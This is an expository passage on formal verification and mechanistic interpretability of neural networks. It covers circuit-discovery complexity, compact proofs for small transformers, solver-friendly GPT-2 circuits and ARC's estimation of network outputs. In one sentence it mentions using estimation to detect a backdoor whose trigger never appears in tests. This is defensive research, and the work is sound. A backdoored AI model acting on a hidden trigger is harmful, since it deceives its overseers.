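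Newer programs compete every year on tasks with time limits. A typical task, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), is to prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when one particular image changes by less than a set amount. Such a claim covers infinitely many inputs, but they all lie close to that one image. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

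### Finding a circuit is also hard

A researcher might first find a small circuit and then prove something about that circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyse how hard it is to find such circuits in networks made of MLP layers. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output by itself.

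Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input. For all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that most experts believe is harder still. This is because one run is enough to check a proposed circuit on a single input, but checking it on every input is itself a problem like the one Katz and colleagues studied. The search remains hard even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

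Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier goal, which is to find a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. We can find one by removing neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The output must change at some point because the complete network gives the right output and an empty one usually does not. The circuit just before the last removal meets the definition, but its other neurons may all be useless.

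Adolfi and colleagues suggest that current circuit-finding tools solve this easier kind of problem. This would help explain why results vary so much with the tools' settings, as in Mahale's experiments on GPT-2 small, and why circuits that work on one set of inputs fail on others. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

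### Short proofs for a small transformer

Knowing how a network works can make a proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each model has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP layer or normalization. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and developed 102 proof strategies.

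In all the models, the head attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to. Each proof strategy uses the weights to calculate an accuracy that the model is certain to reach. This accuracy is still an average, but unlike one measured on a sample, it is guaranteed.

The simplest strategy is to run the model on every input. A much shorter proof uses the way attention combines its inputs. Suppose the input is 50, 3, 17, 20. Whether the model prefers 50 to a given wrong answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each position. Apart from small effects of the order of the numbers, this sum is the average of the sums for 50, 3, 3, 20 and 50, 17, 17, 20. If the model gets both of those right, it must also get the original right, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

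Still shorter strategies calculate the worst case for each part of the model separately and add the results. This can be far too pessimistic, because the worst cases may belong to different inputs. Suppose one part contributes +10 when the largest number is 50 and zero otherwise, while another contributes −10 when it is 50 and zero otherwise. The total is always zero, but the two minimums add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the second part's average effect for each largest number into the first part before taking the minimums. In the example, this gives exactly zero. The table shows averages over the 151 models:

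| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with the averaging step | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 34.9% |

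A shorter proof usually guarantees less, but the last two rows show that a better argument can double the guarantee without making the proof much longer. The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Some strategies replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest component, which reflects only the size of the number attended to. These proofs tended to guarantee more for models in which that component was more dominant.

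The three-number strategy remains feasible with a larger vocabulary. The number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so 50,000 tokens would require about $10^{16}$ operations for inputs of the same length, which current hardware can easily perform. The obstacle is that the argument about mixed inputs applies to a single attention layer. Gross and colleagues did not attempt proofs for models with MLP layers or normalization.

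### Small errors that compound

Even in these models, one natural simplification made the guaranteed accuracy worthless. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. If we multiply them first and then keep only the strongest component, the error is small. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst way the separate errors could combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

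Suppose the errors in three successive matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, consist of entries of +0.01 and −0.01 in no particular pattern. Multiplying a vector by one of these error matrices typically shrinks it to about 0.32 times its length, so all three together shrink it to about 0.03 times its length. But if we know only the size of the entries, we have to allow for all the signs being the same. Each matrix could then make the vector 10 times longer, and all three together could make it 1,000 times longer. Multiplying out the actual matrices would rule this out, but the shorter proof is meant to avoid that work.

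Interference weights pose the same problem. In the earlier example of 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the unintended contributions to one reading typically add up to about 3.9 when every feature is active, but they would add up to about 250 if they all had the same sign. A proof has to use the larger figure unless it relies on the individual weights or some pattern in them. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise does not build up across layers. If so, interference would make proofs harder even if it hardly affected the network's behaviour.

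### A circuit built to be verified

Another approach is to change a network so that a solver can handle it. A solver is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. Solvers work best with addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but transformers also use exponentials, square roots and division. Somani replaced those last three operations in models the size of GPT-2 small.

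In the attention layers, a function called sparsemax takes the place of softmax. It subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. For scores of 1.5, 1 and −1, it gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. In the MLP layers, GELU gives way to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant instead of setting them to zero. For normalization, Somani first tried BandNorm, a replacement made of linear pieces, and later removed normalization altogether by further training. The table shows the loss on web text:

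| Model | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parts | 3.134 | – |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| BandNorm | 3.318 | 0.184 |
| Sparsemax and leaky ReLU, normalization removed | 3.206 | 0.072 |

Most of the final model's extra loss comes from sparsemax. Leaky ReLU adds almost no loss, and removing normalization adds much less than replacing it with BandNorm does.

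Somani measured how much these changes help a solver in a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters. Describing a circuit to the solver took about 113,000 logical statements per connection with BandNorm and about 66,000 without normalization. The remaining difficulty was attention, which multiplies queries by keys. Both depend on the input, and products of two unknown numbers are hard for solvers. Somani therefore replaced the learned attention patterns with short programs that choose positions by simple rules about tokens and their order. This reduced the count to about 31,000 statements per connection, although in a slightly different circuit.

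In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani looked for circuits that perform two tasks perfectly: closing a quotation with the right mark and closing a bracket with the right type. Both require finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Small circuits came close but kept failing on some new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and the next on 255 of 256. The first to get all 512 of its new prompts right included all 144 of the model's attention heads. In the same round, a quotation circuit with 17 connections failed on one prompt. One failure barely changes a circuit's average accuracy, but it disproves the claim that the circuit is right on every input.

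To build a quotation circuit that could pass, Somani then replaced two attention heads with programs and trained only the matrices through which the programs read and write. The final circuit has three connections, running from the embedding through the first MLP layer and one program head to the output. A check in exact arithmetic took 67 seconds and confirmed that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The changes raised the complete model's loss by about 0.036.

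Simply running the circuit would also have shown that it chooses correctly on 1,280 prompts. The proof adds a claim about infinitely many vectors: the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual stream vector changes by up to 0.01. Let $m$ be the right mark's lead over the wrong one, and let $u$ and $v$ be their unembedding vectors. Changes of at most $\epsilon$ per coordinate can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\,\lVert u-v\rVert_1$, where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The choice is therefore safe if

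$$m > \epsilon\,\lVert u-v\rVert_1 .$$

For example, with a lead of 3 and a sum of 150, it is safe against any change below 0.02. The formula is this simple only because the model has no final normalization layer.

Somani rebuilt the attention mechanism for the proof, which covers only the circuit and the listed prompts, so the result does not show that the original model closes quotations this way. With both program heads switched off, the rest of the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way of doing the task. Somani also reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short artificial input outside the list.

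### Estimating an average without running the network

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to avoid compounding errors is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, are developing such estimates. They calculate a network's average output from its weights and an assumed distribution of inputs, without running the network.

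For one ReLU layer this is easy. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables and a neuron reads them with the vector $w$, its average output is

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\lVert w\rVert .$$

The average of $\text{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ is therefore about 0.40 × 5 − 0.40 × 1 = 1.6. A second layer is harder because its inputs are the first layer's outputs, which are not Gaussian or independent.

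*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that summarises the distribution at each layer with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order, from the previous layer's. Including higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

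They tested the method on networks with random weights. They prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised code often took longer to run than sampling.

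The advantage is greatest for rare events. A sample of a million inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability of one in 100 million. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as sampling, the method sometimes came within 30% of probabilities this far below what sampling could detect. A similar method for trained networks might detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in any test.

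Such estimates avoid compounding errors by assuming that unexplained quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the three error matrices above, this assumption gives the realistic factor of 0.03 instead of 1,000. But the assumption can be wrong, so the estimate is not guaranteed for a particular network. The method works well for random weights. In a trained network, specific higher-order relationships between neurons that the current algorithm does not track can become important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm extra information about which relationships matter, updated at every training step, but has not yet shown how.

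Real inputs are another problem, because text does not follow a simple known distribution. In an overview, a researcher at ARC proposes using sample data to estimate the distribution of inputs, then calculating the network's behaviour from its weights, but describes this part of the programme as hardly begun.

Even with a good method of estimation, analysing a network's finished weights could be hopeless if they were scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. ARC therefore plans to follow training and record each piece of structure as it forms, which would require access to more than the final weights.
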